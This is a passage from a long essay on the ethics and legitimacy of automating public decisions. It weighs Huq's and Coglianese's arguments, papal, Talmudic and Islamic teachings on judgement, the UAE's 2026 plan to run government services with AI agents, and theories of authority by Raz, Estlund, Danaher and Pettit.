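Huq argues that machines often make fewer errors than people, and that designers can measure and correct a machine's bias more easily than anyone can correct a judge's. He points out that officials often give no reasons for their decisions. Police don't give written grounds for every street stop, and the US Supreme Court turns away most appeals without explanation. It also isn't clear that a machine is harder to understand than a human mind. A defendant with no legal training may find the criminal justice system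 as opaque as any algorithm.

Huq's reply on dignity is directly relevant to Susienka. He argues that going before an official can be humiliating. A powerful stranger examines your failings, perhaps in public and in a hurry, and may decide against you because she dislikes you, whereas a machine feels no contempt for anyone. Huq thinks that in mass systems such as welfare, people might keep more of their dignity if no human looked at them at all.

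Huq concludes that a person who gets a bad machine decision is owed "a better machine decision rather than a reliably unreliable human one". He would let people go to court to enforce a right to a well-calibrated decision, a term he uses broadly to include due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it rates at 30% go on to do what it predicts. Statistical calibration alone would be a poor guarantee. About 15% of the defendants whom New York's judges released missed court, so a score that rated every one of them at 15% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

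Rejecting an effective model can harm the public, as it did in Flint, Michigan. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which found them at a far lower rate. None of the arguments about dignity applies here, because the model assessed pipes rather than people.

Huq's reply is very strong against the claim that humans are generally more accurate or more open, but weaker on dignity. He answers complaints about bad machines by asking for better ones, and Susienka could answer complaints about cold and hurried judges the same way. Huq's evidence that human decisions often humiliate people doesn't show that a good human decision has nothing special to offer. It does show that a right to a decision by any human, however rushed, would be worth little. To make the right worth having,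 the state would have to pay for judges with enough time for each case.

A right to a good machine is also hard to use. Even a good machine is sometimes wrong, so the victim of a bad prediction can't tell from her own case whether it errs too often. She would need data about thousands of other people, and Robodebt's victims had trouble finding even their own payslips. Huq rejects only a general right to a human decision, so his argument leaves room for a narrower one. According to Coglianese, Huq concedes that machines may do worse than humans at fundamental choices between values.

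### If the public changes its mind

Huq suspects that the wish for a human may be little more than a matter of taste, and that what seems dehumanising to us will seem sensible to our children. Coglianese goes further and expects that calls for a human decision may fade, and that people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision instead. He points to eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who use it are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute.

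That result is striking, but a dispute over a parcel is much less serious than a prison sentence, and eBay's customers can shop elsewhere. The Rutgers surveys found almost no one willing to let AI make final decisions in either 2025 or 2026, though one year is far too short to test a prediction about generations. Claimants at some American agencies now wait years for an official, and Coglianese is more convincing when he says that people may prefer a machine to such a wait.

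How much such a change in opinion would matter depends on why a human decision is valuable. If people are owed one only because they want it, they are no longer owed one when they stop wanting it. If Susienka is right, a prisoner sentenced by a machine would have lost something even if nobody minded, including him. People may stop objecting because they have got used to being treated badly or because they have got over a groundless fear, and we couldn't tell which from polls alone.

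### Which decisions need a person

In most decisions about benefits and permits, the claims that survive Huq's objections are the claims to an explanation and a real hearing. A machine could in principle satisfy both, so these claims limit which machine an agency may use but do not require a human. The argument for a human judge is much stronger when a court sentences someone for a serious crime. A model may estimate more accurately whether the defendant will offend again, but the court must also decide how much he is to blame and condemn him on other people's behalf. There is no agreed measure of accuracy for that part of the decision, which weakens the utilitarian argument most in the cases where the arguments of Susienka and of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are strongest.

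Bail falls between these. The judge is making a prediction, not assigning blame, and a good model might keep thousands of people out of jail. Yet many of the New York defendants whom the model rated riskiest came to court when judges released them. Each defendant is owed a chance to show that he would come too, perhaps because he has just found a job that isn't in the records. If the model can't use that information, a person has to be able to hear him and change the decision.

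The imaginary benefits agency could apply Susienka's argument only where it fits best. Suppose its machine approves 70,000 claims by itself, and officials make a fresh decision on the 30,000 it would refuse. If the machine's error rate of 8% and the officials' rate of 12% hold for both groups, the agency makes 5,600 errors on the first group and 3,600 on the second, or 9,200 in total. That is 2,800 fewer than if officials decided every claim, but 1,200 more than if the machine did. Some of those 1,200 errors would be claims that an official wrongly refused in person.

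## The papal encyclical of 2026 and older religious rules on who may judge

Religious writers asked who may judge long before philosophers argued that respect for a defendant requires a human judge. In one famous Jewish story, the judges overrule a voice from heaven that has the right answer. The most authoritative recent religious statement on automated judgement is *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching). Pope Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). That was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which an earlier Pope Leo wrote about the treatment of industrial workers.

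Leo makes five objections that bear on public decisions. Machines lack mercy and the hope that people can change (paragraph 102). Nobody is accountable for the machine's judgement (103). The systems reflect choices about whose lives count (104). Communities must share in decisions (108 and 109), and having technical power does not give anyone a right to govern (110). A public body could meet some of these objections by running its machine well, but others would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

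### Who answers for a machine's decision

A law could largely meet the objection that nobody answers for the judgement by naming an official who must explain each refusal and correct it on appeal, and who loses her job if she ignores repeated warnings. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), an earlier note on AI from two of the Pope's departments, asks for something similar. It places ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI on human decision-makers and calls for accountability at each stage of the process. It also holds that people who follow a machine's results remain responsible for the power they have delegated to it.

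But one person can answer for only so many decisions. An official who decides 1,000 claims a year can explain why she refused a particular widow's claim. The director of the imaginary benefits agency, whose machine decides 100,000 claims a year, can explain why she chose the machine and how she tested it. She answers for a policy that produces 8,000 errors a year, but the widow wants someone to explain the error in her own case. The widow could get that by appealing to a person, if she has the time and energy.

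American evangelicals hold a different view of accountability. In 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, a large Protestant denomination, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signatories accept AI as an aid to moral decisions but deny that people can or should hand over moral accountability to it. They say God will judge only human beings, including for what their tools do.

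If accountability can't be handed over, the officials behind Robodebt were accountable whether or not anyone punished them. This doctrine is strict, but it doesn't require an official in every case. A director could answer for using a machine she had tested carefully, and she would have to answer for 4,000 additional errors a year if she kept officials she knew to be worse than the machine.

### Choices, authority and a share in the decision

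Greater accuracy cannot remove the choices built into a machine, such as the choice to have the healthcare algorithm predict costs instead of needs. Officials' rules and habits embody such choices too, but a machine's designers usually have to write theirs down. If an agency publishes that it counts a wrongful denial as five times as bad as a wrongful payment, claimants can dispute that ratio. They would struggle to work out an official's ratio from past decisions.

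Leo's objection that technical power confers no right to govern would apply even to a perfect machine, because it concerns legitimacy. A company can't acquire authority over benefit claims by building a machine that decides them well, and a minister can't acquire it by buying the machine. But a parliament with the right to govern could presumably authorise the machine and later withdraw that authority. The objection therefore limits who may decide to automate but doesn't settle whether they should.

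The pope's call for communities to share in decisions also applies to how a machine comes into use. Amsterdam consulted a council of benefit recipients about its fraud model, heard that they opposed it and went ahead anyway. Whether the city shared the decision depends on whether a community is entitled to a vote or only to a hearing. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican appeals to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that higher authorities should not take over what smaller communities can do for themselves. This principle suggests that communities are owed more than a hearing, though it doesn't obviously give claimants a veto over a machine that would help people in other towns.

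### How the passage on mercy changed

The passage on mercy is the hardest for a machine to satisfy. Its wording comes from *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (Pope Francis, 2023), a speech to technologists, philosophers and church officials in Rome three years before the encyclical. Francis urged caution about delegating social and economic judgements to algorithms that process data on people's characteristics and past behaviour. He said that such data can carry society's prejudices, and that nobody should lose the chance to change because of what they once did. He ended by saying that "we cannot allow algorithms" to exclude compassion, mercy, forgiveness or the hope that people can change.

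The Vatican repeated these words in paragraph 94 of *Antiqua et Nova* and applied them to social scoring. The note defines social scoring as using AI to evaluate people by their behaviour, characteristics or history, which is broad enough to include a bail score. An online commentary, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, observes that the encyclical has much more authority than the earlier note. Leo also changed Francis's point from what people must not let algorithms do to what the systems lack.

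The difference matters because designers can act on Francis's demand. They could make a bail tool ignore missed court dates more than five years old, or give a judge the power to release anyone the tool would jail. Either change might reduce accuracy, and a court could measure by how much. But if the objection is that a machine has no mercy, no such change will help.

Whether Leo is right depends on what mercy is. Someone shows mercy when she could justly insist on a penalty and chooses not to. A machine that waives the penalty for every first offence is applying a more lenient rule, which may be excellent but is arguably not mercy. Many people need a lenient rule more than they need mercy, as did the Dutch parents who lost their childcare benefits.

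Mercy also makes accuracy harder to interpret. Suppose an official accepts a late claim from a woman who missed the deadline because her son had just died, and the law allows no exceptions. This counts as an error if accuracy is measured by legal eligibility. If 4,000 of the officials' 12,000 errors were of this kind and none of the machine's 8,000 were, both would make the same number of real mistakes and the machine would have no advantage. But a third of the officials' errors would have to be acts of kindness, which seems high for any bureaucracy. The war-crimes experiment also suggests that kindness can be unfair.

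Hope is easier to reconcile with prediction. Many of the released New York defendants whom the model rated riskiest came to court, so a judge could reasonably hope that such a man would turn up. A risk score already includes that possibility, but it can't represent his future as something he still has to decide, and that seems to be a large part of what both popes mean.

A state can preserve mercy without having officials make every decision if officials can grant mercy afterwards. Presidents can pardon people whom courts have correctly convicted, but courts must still be careful about guilt. Similarly, a machine could calculate who owes the benefits agency money, and an official could forgive the debt. This works less well for sentencing, where deciding how much leniency to show is part of the judgement.

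### The oven of Akhnai

The Talmud, the main collection of ancient rabbinic law and argument, contains a more radical defence of human judgement. In a story in Bava Metzia 59b, Rabbi Eliezer and his colleagues disagree about whether a certain kind of oven can become ritually impure. He thinks it can't, and they outvote him. He calls for miracles to prove his point, and they happen, but his colleagues don't change their minds.

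Then a voice from heaven asks why they are arguing with Eliezer, since the law is as he says in every case. In the translation from Yeshivat Har Etzion (2024), an Israeli religious academy, Rabbi Joshua stands up and replies, "It is not in heaven." Rabbi Jeremiah explains that God gave the Torah at Mount Sinai and wrote in it that people should follow the majority, so the rabbis pay no attention to heavenly voices. Later someone asks the prophet Elijah how God reacted. Elijah says that God laughed and admitted that his sons had defeated him.

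This is an extreme case for the dispute over automation, because the voice makes no errors and the rabbis don't question its reliability. Yeshivat Har Etzion takes the story to mean that the majority's view prevails even when it contradicts the truth as heaven sees it. On this reading, people who have received a law are entitled to work out its meaning themselves, and an answer from elsewhere would be no substitute.

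On another reading, the law provides that the majority settles disputes. In that case, the rabbis were not wrong about what the law required, because their vote decided it, and the voice was right about a different question. A utilitarian would then say that the story is not an example of preferring human judgement to accuracy, because an accurate answer was one that matched the majority's ruling. But if accuracy is measured that way, no machine can be shown to be more accurate than the majority.

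A reader asked the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham in *Halakhic Ruling by AI* ("halakhic" means relating to Jewish religious law) whether the principle that the law is not in heaven means Jews should reject rulings from a machine. The reader cited the Maharal, a rabbi in 16th-century Prague, who taught that a person must study properly and rule by his own sincere judgement, even if his ruling is wrong.

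The argument applies less strongly to machines than to heavenly voices. People build machines and train them on human rulings, so a machine's answer doesn't come from outside the human tradition. More importantly, the lawgiver gave the rabbis their authority. A legislature that gives authority to judges can give some of it elsewhere, and nothing in the story shows why it shouldn't. The story also doesn't support deciding by opinion poll, because its majority is made up of scholars who have studied and debated the question.

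Later in the story, the rabbis burned the things that Eliezer had declared pure and ostracised him, according to the translation in the Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai*. When he heard, his grief made crops fail and caused the death of the head of the rabbinic court, according to My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59*. *Bava Metzia 59* cites the scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein, who concludes that God accepts majority rule but not as an excuse for causing pain. An agency that keeps its officials on principle can hardly tell the 4,000 additional people who get wrong decisions that the matter is closed, because those people have lost something even if the officials had every right to decide.

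### What a judge can see

Another Talmudic saying, "A judge has only what his eyes see," excuses honest mistakes. Sefaria's *NLP And Psak*, a set of texts for discussing machine-made rulings, includes the story behind it. Rabbi Judah the Patriarch had to judge by colour whether a sample of blood was impure. At night he ruled that it was. In the morning it looked different, and he thought the poor light had misled him. When the colour changed again, he decided the blood had been impure from the start and was fading.

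The saying protects a judge who rules on the evidence before her and turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't tell her to avoid better evidence. Judah looked again by daylight and was willing to change his ruling twice, so his example doesn't support an official who refuses to look at a machine's advice. The story seems to favor letting a machine advise the judge, who should see as much as she can and then decide.

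Some rabbis doubt that a machine can understand a case properly. Brand's *Can Artificial Intelligence Pasken?* summarises 2023 interviews with four ultra-Orthodox rabbis ("pasken" means to give a religious ruling). They were sceptical partly because they thought human judgement and experience mattered, as well as the ability to process large amounts of information.

Abraham is less sure that this rules machines out. In *Man and Machine—May the Lord Save*, he argues that understanding a person's situation from the inside is a deeper problem than finding the right texts. But a human rabbi can also be too far from someone's experience to understand it. He thinks a machine may be able to imitate empathy if empathy mostly means processing information about the person's condition.

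Part of this objection can be tested. A model trained on thousands of homeless people's cases may assess a homeless claimant's circumstances more accurately than a wealthy official would. It might therefore serve her better if she needs those circumstances understood in order to get the right decision. But imitated empathy is not enough if she needs another person to share her distress, and the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* says that no AI can genuinely experience empathy.

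### The judge who errs

Muslims have a related teaching about honest error. According to a hadith, a report of the Prophet Muhammad's words, a judge who rules to the best of his knowledge receives a double reward if he is right and a single one if he is wrong. The hadith appears as *Sahih al-Bukhari 7352* in one of the most respected Sunni collections. In the version at Hadith Unlocked, the judge must have tried his best to decide correctly.

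In the hadith, human judgement has value in itself, because a judge who makes an honest effort is rewarded even when he is wrong. Correctness still matters, since a correct ruling doubles the reward. In the oven story, by contrast, the majority's ruling prevails over the correct answer. The difference is clearer in another well-known hadith, where the Prophet warns that he judges by what he hears, and that anyone who wins his brother's property by arguing better has won a piece of hellfire. The ruling stands even though the winner has no right to the property.

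A machine can't earn the reward, since there is nobody there to try, but this doesn't show that people are better off with human judges. The judge gets the reward while somebody else bears the loss from her mistake, and it would be odd to subject claimants to more wrong decisions so that officials can gain merit from honest mistakes. The teaching makes better sense as reassurance for conscientious people, who might refuse to be judges if every honest error counted against them. A machine needs no such encouragement. The condition that a judge must try her best even counts in favour of machines as advisers, because a judge who knows that a well-tested tool would catch some of her mistakes and won't look at it has hardly tried her best.

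Muslim writers on AI mostly discuss fatwas, which are scholars' opinions on religious law. Usmonov, a researcher at Ibn Haldun University in Turkey, argues that automated fatwas lack independent reasoning, intention and divine inspiration, all of which a legitimate ruling needs. *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, from the Malaysian university UMK, allows AI to support the work but never to take on the authority of a mufti, the scholar who issues the fatwa.

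A fatwa is not legally binding, so it isn't a public decision in the sense used here. Someone who thinks even advice needs a qualified human may object even more strongly to a machine that can send people to jail. Still, the requirements fit some decisions much better than others. Intention may be essential when a scholar interprets God's will, but it is hard to see what it adds to calculating a housing benefit.

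Islamic law also has a method that partly resembles utilitarian reasoning. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Yaqeen Institute, recommends a "jurisprudence of balancing" for cases where a technology brings both benefits and risks, but leaves many particular questions open. A Muslim jurist who used this method would still have to consider the machine's lower error rate, even if other religious principles limited how far he could act on it.

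### The duty to save life

Jewish law contains a strong reason to use the better method when lives are at stake. The duty to save life overrides almost every other commandment, including the ban on working on the Sabbath, and even a possible danger to life is enough. Under the Talmud's rule for the fast of Yom Kippur, people must feed a sick person who says he needs food, even if a hundred others say he doesn't, because following the majority might kill him.

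Under this duty, the better method is the one that misses fewer dangers, even if it makes more errors overall. A city's ambulance dispatchers might overlook 60 life-threatening emergencies a year and send 3,000 ambulances to people who don't need them, while a machine would overlook 40 and send 3,500. The machine would make 480 more errors, but if each overlooked emergency costs a life and the needless trips delay nobody else, it would save 20 more people a year. Someone who takes the duty seriously would need a very good reason to keep the dispatchers in charge.

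Rabbi Daniel Nevins's *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019) examines which principles of Jewish law should apply to machines that make moral choices. The law committee of the Conservative movement, a branch of Judaism between Orthodox and Reform, approved the opinion by 18 votes to none. In a later summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, Nevins says that machines may help people make and carry out momentous decisions, but that a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death.

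This need not conflict with the duty. The head of the ambulance service could take responsibility for the machine, monitor it and switch it off if it fails, without approving each dispatch. If Nevins's rule required a person to approve every call, and people died because of the delay, the duty would be a strong reason against the rule.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* is stricter. It says that humans must always make the decisions about a patient's treatment and should never delegate them to AI. It also rejects using AI to choose who gets treatment mainly on economic or efficiency grounds, because this can penalise the most fragile. That worry is reasonable when efficiency means saving money, but much less so when it means that fewer patients die. If doctors with a machine's advice do worse than the machine alone, more patients will die under the Vatican's rule, and its defenders should explain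 why it is still justified.

### Citizens who do not share the faith

A Catholic may accept the passage on mercy because a pope taught it, but her atheist neighbour has no such reason, and a law that keeps human officials will apply to both of them. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) that citizens should settle fundamental political questions by reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. He allowed them to give religious reasons too, provided they eventually offer public reasons sufficient to support the same law.

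An atheist can easily accept most of Leo's objections. Someone should answer for a wrong decision, claimants should know what an algorithm counts as harm, and building a good machine gives a company no authority over anyone. His objection about mercy is harder to accept without religious belief. Part of it matches the secular view that people can reform and that the law should give them a chance to. The rest is close to the secular argument from respect, and an atheist who rejects that argument has no reason to accept Leo's version.

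The rabbis' authority to overrule the heavenly voice is harder to put in secular terms, because it depends on God having given the Torah to Israel at Sinai. A secular version would be that people who live under a law should have the final word on its meaning. That is a respectable democratic principle, but it supports giving the final word to an elected parliament at least as well as it supports having a human judge in every case.

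Critics of Rawls think he asks too much of believers. The Christian philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objected that many religious people feel bound to base their politics on their faith, so asking them to find other reasons treats them unequally. The popes have generally tried to offer nonreligious reasons anyway. Pope Francis said that true consensus needs an inclusive dialogue in which people seek the truth together, and he made human dignity the common standard. But believers and unbelievers can both appeal to dignity and still disagree about whether a correct decision by a machine violates it.

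Utilitarians also have to justify their doctrine to citizens who don't share it. Rawls counted utilitarianism, when people apply it to the whole of life, among the comprehensive doctrines that reasonable citizens may reject. If a believer is told that a public body must minimise total harm, she can fairly ask why that principle should bind her. Almost anyone can accept that making 4,000 fewer errors is a reason to use the machine, but the claim that nothing else may count against using it is a moral doctrine that needs as much public defence as the papal one.

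The state can sometimes avoid choosing between them by granting an exemption. If 5% of the agency's claimants object to a machine on religious grounds, officials could decide their claims and the machine could decide the rest. The agency would make 8,200 errors instead of 8,000, and the additional errors would all affect claimants who had asked for a person. This would satisfy a believer who wants a human judge for herself, but one who thinks nobody should have to face a machine as a judge would still have to persuade the other 95%.

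## The United Arab Emirates' plan to automate half of government services

On 23 April 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven Gulf monarchies, announced that it would move half of the federal government's services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is software that works through a series of steps toward a goal, making choices along the way with little supervision. Some citizens help choose an advisory council, but nobody can vote the cabinet out. The plan therefore challenges Pope Leo's claim that technical power gives nobody a right to govern, because the cabinet could make the software work very well without needing the consent of the people subject to its decisions.

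### What the government has announced

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, said the plan's aim was "autonomous execution and decision-making" in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He said that AI could already carry out a series of actions without human intervention, and that the government would assess ministers partly on how fast they adopted it. According to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026), he wrote on X that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", which counts as automation as this report uses the term.

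Officials have since described a larger role for people. In May the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026) presents them mostly as help for staff. The customer-service agent, for example, finds information for the employee dealing with the customer. Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) reports that in August the organisers of a workshop for federal officials gave their core principle as "human leads, AI enables".

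In October, Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, said that no agent would make decisions that could affect a person's livelihood, "especially at this point", because nobody knows what the technology can really do. According to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026), officials had reviewed every government service and found that about 70% could tolerate some AI, while the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%. Al Olama gave passport renewal as an example of a suitable task for an agent. Every agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions, and both people and other agents audit it.

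The cabinet told each ministry to form a team under its minister and approved a first package of services for citizens, residents and businesses, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. It is also training 80,000 federal employees. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* describes a workshop that asked each of the 50 federal entities to pick a service or process, redesign it around agents and launch it within 90 days. In November the cabinet approved a full strategy. Mira, an assistant that lets people request services in their own words, is due to open in March 2027.

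How much the government will automate is still unclear. According to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report from the state news agency WAM, the November strategy aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of operations. A ministry could arguably meet that target with agents that make no decisions. The limit on livelihoods is also vague, since a tax audit can close a shop and a refused residence permit can cost someone a job. Presight, an Abu Dhabi company, told The National (2026) that it already processes two million decisions a day within the government, but that figure doesn't show how many of them determine anyone's rights.

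The accuracy targets are no clearer. In May, Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who runs the project, announced a target of 100% improvement in the accuracy and quality of decisions, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026). The November target was a 90% improvement in the quality and accuracy of government outputs. If accuracy means the share of decisions that are right, an agency that gets 88% right can't improve by 90%, because it would have to get 167% right. If the target means 90% fewer errors, the imaginary benefits agency would go from 12,000 wrong decisions a year to 1,200, far fewer than the 8,000 its machine would make. Officials announced both targets without a starting error rate, so an outsider couldn't check whether the government had met them.

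### The case for the plan and the case against it

The government's case is mostly about time and capacity. Al Gergawi expects training and agents to give 80,000 employees the productive capacity of 800,000, and he says people will have more time for their families and businesses. The government has promised to introduce the agents in phases and to assess their performance as it goes. A utilitarian should take the time saved seriously, because someone who waits three months for a correct permit may be worse off than someone who gets a wrong answer in a day and a correction within the week.

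Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, called the plan reckless within weeks of the announcement. They point to the failures of automated welfare in several countries and expect agents to make such failures worse by spreading each mistake to thousands of people. They add that each decision an agent makes builds on the last, so it may be impossible to trace the cause of a harm by the time it appears. As with Robodebt, the burden of proving the machine wrong would fall hardest on people with little time, money or command of the language.

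The argument from scale also supports using agents, because a correction to an agent reaches thousands of people at once, just as an error does. The argument about sequences of steps is stronger, and it applies to accuracy as well as to tracing causes. If a decision depends on five steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it decides only about 90% of cases correctly. Someone who tested each step separately might think the agent much more accurate than it is.

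Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also object that the government judges ministries by how quickly they adopt AI, which they call "a vendor's metric". This is probably their best point, though it doesn't depend on a philosophical argument. A minister whose career depends on launching agents quickly has little reason to look hard for the agents' mistakes.

One of their examples is a migrant worker whose residence renewal fails because an agent can't interpret his employer's filings. Under the limit Al Olama announced six months later, that case should go to a person. But the worker couldn't enforce a remark a minister made at a conference.

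Finally, they warn that automation erodes democratic accountability through a series of purchasing decisions. This warning applies less to the Emirates than to countries that might copy them. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* describes the country as having no democratic checks and limited press freedom, so it has little democratic accountability to lose.

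### When following someone helps people do better

If good results are enough to give a government the right to decide, the lack of elections may not matter. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered the best-known theory of how results can give someone that right. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that someone normally has authority over you if following her instructions would help you act on your own reasons better than working things out for yourself. For example, you have a reason to take enough medicine to get well but not enough to poison yourself, so you should follow the pharmacist's instructions instead of guessing the dose. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. A matchmaker isn't entitled to choose your husband even if she is an excellent judge of whom you would be happy with.

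An automated tax office could pass this test. A shopkeeper has a reason to pay the tax she owes, and if she works it out wrongly 30% of the time while the agent errs 8% of the time, she will pay the right amount more often by using the agent's figure. The test doesn't require an election, so an unelected government could pass it too. Authority of this kind would vary from person to person, however, because an accountant who makes fewer mistakes than the agent would not have this reason to accept its figure.

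Raz's theory fits decisions about what people get less well than decisions about what they must do. An AI agent that stops a widow's pension isn't helping her act on her reasons. But the theory does apply to the official handling her case, who has a reason to pay everyone who qualifies. The benefits agency's officials would make fewer errors if they always deferred to the AI, so according to the theory they should, unless having a person decide matters more than getting the decision right.

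The dispute is over which decisions fall under that exception. Susienka thinks a prisoner is owed a judge who can appreciate what the sentence means for his life, and so would include sentencing. Hardly anyone would include passport renewals. Raz's theory explains why the two differ, but it can't help people who disagree about benefit claims until they have settled how much it matters that a human decides.

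### Why knowing better may not be enough

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund rejects this step from knowledge to power. He grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. For example, your sister may be right that you spend too much, but that doesn't entitle her to control your bank account.

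Estlund argues that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. Many mistaken views qualify, though crazy or vicious ones don't. The test is whether people could accept the justification without abandoning their reasonable views, so a poll of whether they do accept it can't settle the matter. Rule by the wise fails the test because reasonable people disagree about who is wise. If a country gave more power to graduates, an objector could reasonably suspect that graduates share some bias nobody has identified.

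Results still matter to Estlund, who defends democracy partly because he thinks it does better than choosing policies at random. He would prefer the more accurate of two procedures if both were acceptable in his sense.

Estlund's objection has little force against a machine's measured accuracy. An agency can measure errors in a way that nobody can measure wisdom, and it would be unreasonable to reject a fair test that found the machine wrong in 8% of cases and officials wrong in 12%. But a reasonable person can reject the choice of what to count. Decent people could disagree, for example, about whether one wrongful denial is as bad as two wrongful payments or five. The objection has much more force against the claim that the machine's designers were entitled to pick that number.

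John Danaher, a philosopher of law, adapted Estlund's argument to rule by algorithm in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some public decisions have better and worse answers, whatever procedure people use to reach them.
2. Algorithms are becoming better than people at finding the better answers, so governments have a reason to rely on them more.
3. A public decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it can take part in the process and understand it.
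4. Many algorithms work in ways that those people can neither influence nor follow.

Conclusion: relying on such algorithms threatens legitimacy, even when their answers are right.

Danaher says governments could resist the algorithms and lose their benefits, or try to accommodate them, for example by having people review the results or making the algorithms easier to interpret. He doubts that either response would work without sacrificing something else we value, partly because a reviewer who can't follow an algorithm can't do much to check it.

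The third premise sets a high standard, since few people understand how a tax office reaches its figures now, and fewer have had any part in it. The fourth is true of only some systems. An agent that checks a passport's expiry date and whether the holder has paid the fee follows rules that anyone could read. The Emirati control tower might make more complicated agents easier to understand, since it records each agent's actions and "thoughts". But in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, Al Olama describes the log as a way for the government to understand what its agents are doing. Danaher's argument requires that a person refused a permit can also understand what the agent did.

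### Freedom from the official behind the desk

In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) see the loss of human discretion as a gain in freedom. They draw on the republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party), whose leading modern writer is Philip Pettit. This tradition holds that you are unfree if someone can interfere in your life as he pleases, even if he never does. Pettit calls this domination. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because her life depends on his staying kind.

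Laws reduce domination by binding officials to rules, but someone has to apply the rules. A police officer who may search anyone he reasonably suspects still has a little power to dominate people. Pettit thinks such discretion is harmless if citizens have equal influence over the laws, can contest decisions and have good grounds to trust the officials. Sparks and Jayaram reply that a person is still at the officer's mercy during the search, and that police forces often lack the trust Pettit requires.

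They argue that an automated system can't dominate anyone, because it has no will. It applies the same rule to everyone, so people can plan around it, and nobody has to flatter it. People who have never needed a favour from a clerk can easily underrate that last advantage. A foreign worker whose permit depends on an official's mood might be glad to deal with a machine instead, even if it made as many mistakes as he did.

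Sparks and Jayaram argue that even if the machine only carries out the will of whoever installed it, it is still an improvement, because a ruler who must set the rules in advance can't pick on people case by case. But they don't think this is enough for full republican freedom, which also requires that the people's representatives, or someone acting for them, introduce the system, that citizens can contest its decisions, and that it gives weight only to factors everyone can accept. A bank's loan software fails, they say, because the customers have no control over the bankers.

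### Who controls the agents

The Emirati plan fails the first of these conditions, because the ministers introducing the agents don't answer to voters. Residents could still benefit from having fixed rules instead of changeable officials. But Sheikh Mohammed wants agents that make improvements in real time, and an agent whose criteria changed from day to day would remove much of that benefit.

Taking discretion away from officials can also give their superiors more of it. Suppose 100 officials decide 1,000 benefit claims each, and a minister secretly orders them to refuse everyone from a town that held a protest. He needs nearly all of them to obey, and any one of them could refuse or call a journalist. If a machine decides the claims, he needs the cooperation of only the few engineers who can alter it. Automation removes the discretion that lets a clerk be petty, but that discretion also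 lets him delay carrying out a cruel order.

Private companies may also gain power. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that 17 technology partners have joined the government's platform for building agents. Al Olama says that only a responsible Emirati body may deploy an agent, and the cabinet wants at least 90% of its agentic systems to run on secure government infrastructure. These are sensible precautions against the companies, but they give residents no more control over the government.

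Albania, which does hold elections, has tried something similar. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as the minister for public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) recounts his argument that AI would reduce corruption by limiting human discretion over tenders, which is close to Sparks and Jayaram's reasoning. The state agency behind Diella answers directly to Rama. That December, prosecutors placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest, alleging that they had steered contracts to favoured companies, according to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*. The allegations concern people and not the software, but software offers little protection against corruption if the people who run it are corrupt. In October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected an opposition challenge,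 mainly because it could not review the decrees in the way the opposition had asked. 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the court also held that responsibility for public powers stays with the official who legally holds them, and that a technological tool cannot create, transfer or replace those powers, so on its reading Diella was never a minister.

### Approval, accuracy and the right to decide

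People in the Emirates may well welcome the plan. The National mentions a KPMG survey that found them far more optimistic about AI than the global average, although people can be optimistic about AI without wanting it to decide their cases. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that even wholehearted approval would not make such a system legitimate. Someone who calls a use of facial recognition illegitimate means that nobody has the right to use it that way, and a poll showing that most people disagree would not refute her.

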